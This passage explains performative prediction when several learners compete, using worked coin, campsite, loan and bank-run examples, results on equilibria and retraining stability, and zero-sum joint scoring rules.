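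Narang and colleagues call the joint maximum the "social optimum", but it takes only the companies into account, not their passengers. In the example, passengers pay $1.67 less at the Nash equilibrium than they would if the companies colluded.

### Price-taking in large markets

A learner with little influence over its data resembles a price-taker, and the definition of Nash equilibrium yields a general bound. Let P be the first learner's performative power, the most that it can change its data by switching models, here while its rivals keep theirs. As before, K is the most that its loss can change per unit of change in the data. In a Nash equilibrium, every alternative θ₁′ satisfies

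L₁(D₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁) ≤ L₁(D₁(θ₁′, θ₂), θ₁′) ≤ L₁(D₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁′) + KP

The first inequality is the Nash condition. The second holds because the switch changes the data by at most P. So no alternative fits the current data better by more than KP, and a Nash equilibrium is almost stable when every learner's influence is small. For five coin learners, KP is 0.0105, while the best alternative improves the fit by 0.0001.

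In *Performative Power*, Hardt and colleagues bound the distance between a market equilibrium and stable models. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* contains an analogous result for prediction markets, where traders bet on an event and the market price serves as a forecast. If each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium price is close to a forecast that comes true.

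Both results depend on how much influence each participant has, so having many participants is not enough. Suppose one forecaster has 90 percent of the influence on the coin, and ten others have 1 percent each. A learner with share s chooses θ = q/(1 − εs). The large forecaster therefore settles at 0.321, close to the 0.333 it would choose alone, and the small ones settle at 0.264.

Hardt and colleagues show that in markets where firms offer perfect substitutes, even two competitors can have no performative power. If one demands more of its applicants, they can go to the other instead of changing their data. Hardt and colleagues compare this to Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of the same product undercut each other until neither can charge more than its costs. The coin example is closer to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and each keeps some influence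 over the price. A forecaster's influence on the coin shrinks only gradually because the coin can't switch to a rival.

### Learners that move together

Competition limits how much each learner can steer the population, but the learners together still influence it. Publishing forecasts still raises the coin's bias from 0.2 to about 0.25, however many forecasters there are. In the loan version, most of the harm to weaker applicants therefore remains, and no single lender could prevent it by changing its model.

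Similar learners may steer the population as a single learner would, without agreeing to. Suppose that five coin learners all retrain from 0.2 to 0.24, and each then estimates its own influence from this history, as the single learner did earlier. Each learner's true influence is only 0.04, but it estimates 0.2 because the others moved at the same time and it attributes the whole effect to its own model. If all five optimize on this estimate, they settle at 0.333, the best forecast for them as a group. Independent random changes to their forecasts would let them estimate their true influence, but learners that copy the same vendor's updates don't make such changes.

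Competition also has less effect if each additional learner adds influence. Suppose two learners each influence the coin as much as a single one did, so that q = 0.2 + 0.2(θ₁ + θ₂). Retraining then leads both to 0.333, whereas at the Nash equilibrium both choose 0.5. At 0.5, they forecast heads with certainty when X = +1, although the true chance is 90 percent.

### Retraining that never settles

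Several learners can also destabilize each other. In *Multi-agent performative prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners who predict the same outcome. They show that small updates can lead to a forecast that is both stable and optimal, while larger updates can make the process unstable and eventually chaotic.

A simple example shows how adding learners can have this effect. Suppose n apps forecast how full a campsite will be. A high forecast makes the site look attractive but deters people who dislike crowds, and each app reaches additional campers. If all the apps forecast p, the share of places taken is

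0.95n × p(1 − p)

Every week, the apps retrain and use the previous week's occupancy as their forecast. With two apps, the forecasts settle at 47 percent, and with three at 65 percent. With four, a forecast of 74 percent would come true, but retraining doesn't lead there. Occupancy keeps moving irregularly between about 18 and 95 percent, and small differences between starting forecasts grow. Two series of forecasts that start at 30 and 30.1 percent stay within three percentage points of each other for 12 weeks, but in week 17 one is at 66 percent and the other at 93 percent.

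The four apps can avoid this by forecasting the average occupancy of all past weeks. Each new week then changes the forecast less, and it settles at 74 percent.

Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result about such cautious methods. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the history of jointly deployed models is a nearly stable mixture for all of them, however the population responds. The shortfall from stability is at most the largest regret per round among the learners. The result requires no condition on ρ, but the forecasts themselves need not settle. It applies to combinations of models that were deployed together. If each learner later drew a model independently from its own history, the new combinations could produce data that none of the learners had seen.

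Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, try to make ordinary retraining converge instead. Their algorithm uses changes in the slopes of the learners' losses between rounds to estimate how strongly the population responds. It then penalizes the square of each learner's parameters strongly enough for retraining to converge. The table shows one setting from each of three simulations.

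| Simulation | With penalty | Ordinary retraining | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasting platforms, total error | 0.027 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 28 oil exporters, total revenue | $618 billion | $85 billion | $433 billion |
| Uber and Lyft, total revenue | $228,000 | $208,000 | $212,000 |

The result reached with the penalty is stable only for the penalized losses. In the 2020 example with no stable model, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Adding a penalty of 1.5θ² to the squared loss makes 0.4 a stable forecast. The outcome is then always 1, so a learner without the penalty would immediately switch to forecasting 1. The penalty also changes the prices and exports that the simulated players choose, so their higher revenue doesn't show that the algorithm came closer to a stable equilibrium of the original game.

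Real learners retrain on samples, so sampling error affects every round. Zhang and colleagues derive the distribution of this error for several learners, under essentially the same condition on ρ as Narang and colleagues. For large samples, the error is approximately normal. Its variance depends on all the earlier rounds, because an error in one model changes the data for the next. For coin learners who all see the same tosses, a fifth of each error carries over, so the variance eventually is only about 4 percent higher than in a single round. If nine tenths carried over, it would be more than five times the single-round variance. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under regularity conditions, no other estimator of this kind is more precise in large samples.

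### Scoring forecasters against each other

Someone who pays for forecasts can limit steering even without a large market. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss.

The idea also works for the coin. Suppose two learners influence it equally, and each wants to minimize its own loss minus its rival's. For the first learner, this difference is

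(1/4 − 2qθ₁ + θ₁²) − (1/4 − 2qθ₂ + θ₂²) = (θ₁ − θ₂)(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2q)

Putting q = 0.2 + 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂) into this turns it into

(0.8θ₁² − 0.4θ₁) − (0.8θ₂² − 0.4θ₂)

The first learner controls only the first bracket, which is smallest at θ₁ = 0.25 whatever the second learner does. The second learner's best choice is also 0.25. Two forecasters are therefore enough to produce the stable forecast, which forecasters would otherwise approach only in a very large market. When both make the same forecast, a more predictable coin lowers their losses equally, so neither gains an advantage by using its forecast to influence the coin.

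Commercial competition may have a similar effect if customers choose the more accurate service. But a bank bears its own losses on bad loans, and a rival's losses don't compensate for them.

Zero-sum scoring can also determine which of several honest forecasts prevails. In the earlier bank-run example, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would come true. Suppose readers respond to the average of two forecasts. If both forecasters say 90 percent, one can win by switching to 20 percent, because the average drops to 55 percent and the true chance of a run drops to 53.8 percent, which is closer to 20 than to 90. If both say 10 percent, neither can win by switching, and this is the only equilibrium in which neither forecaster randomizes.

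That is fortunate for the bank, but it depends on the tipping point, which is the middle forecast that comes true. If it were 40 percent instead of 60, the only such equilibrium would be at 90 percent, and the competition would favor a bank run.
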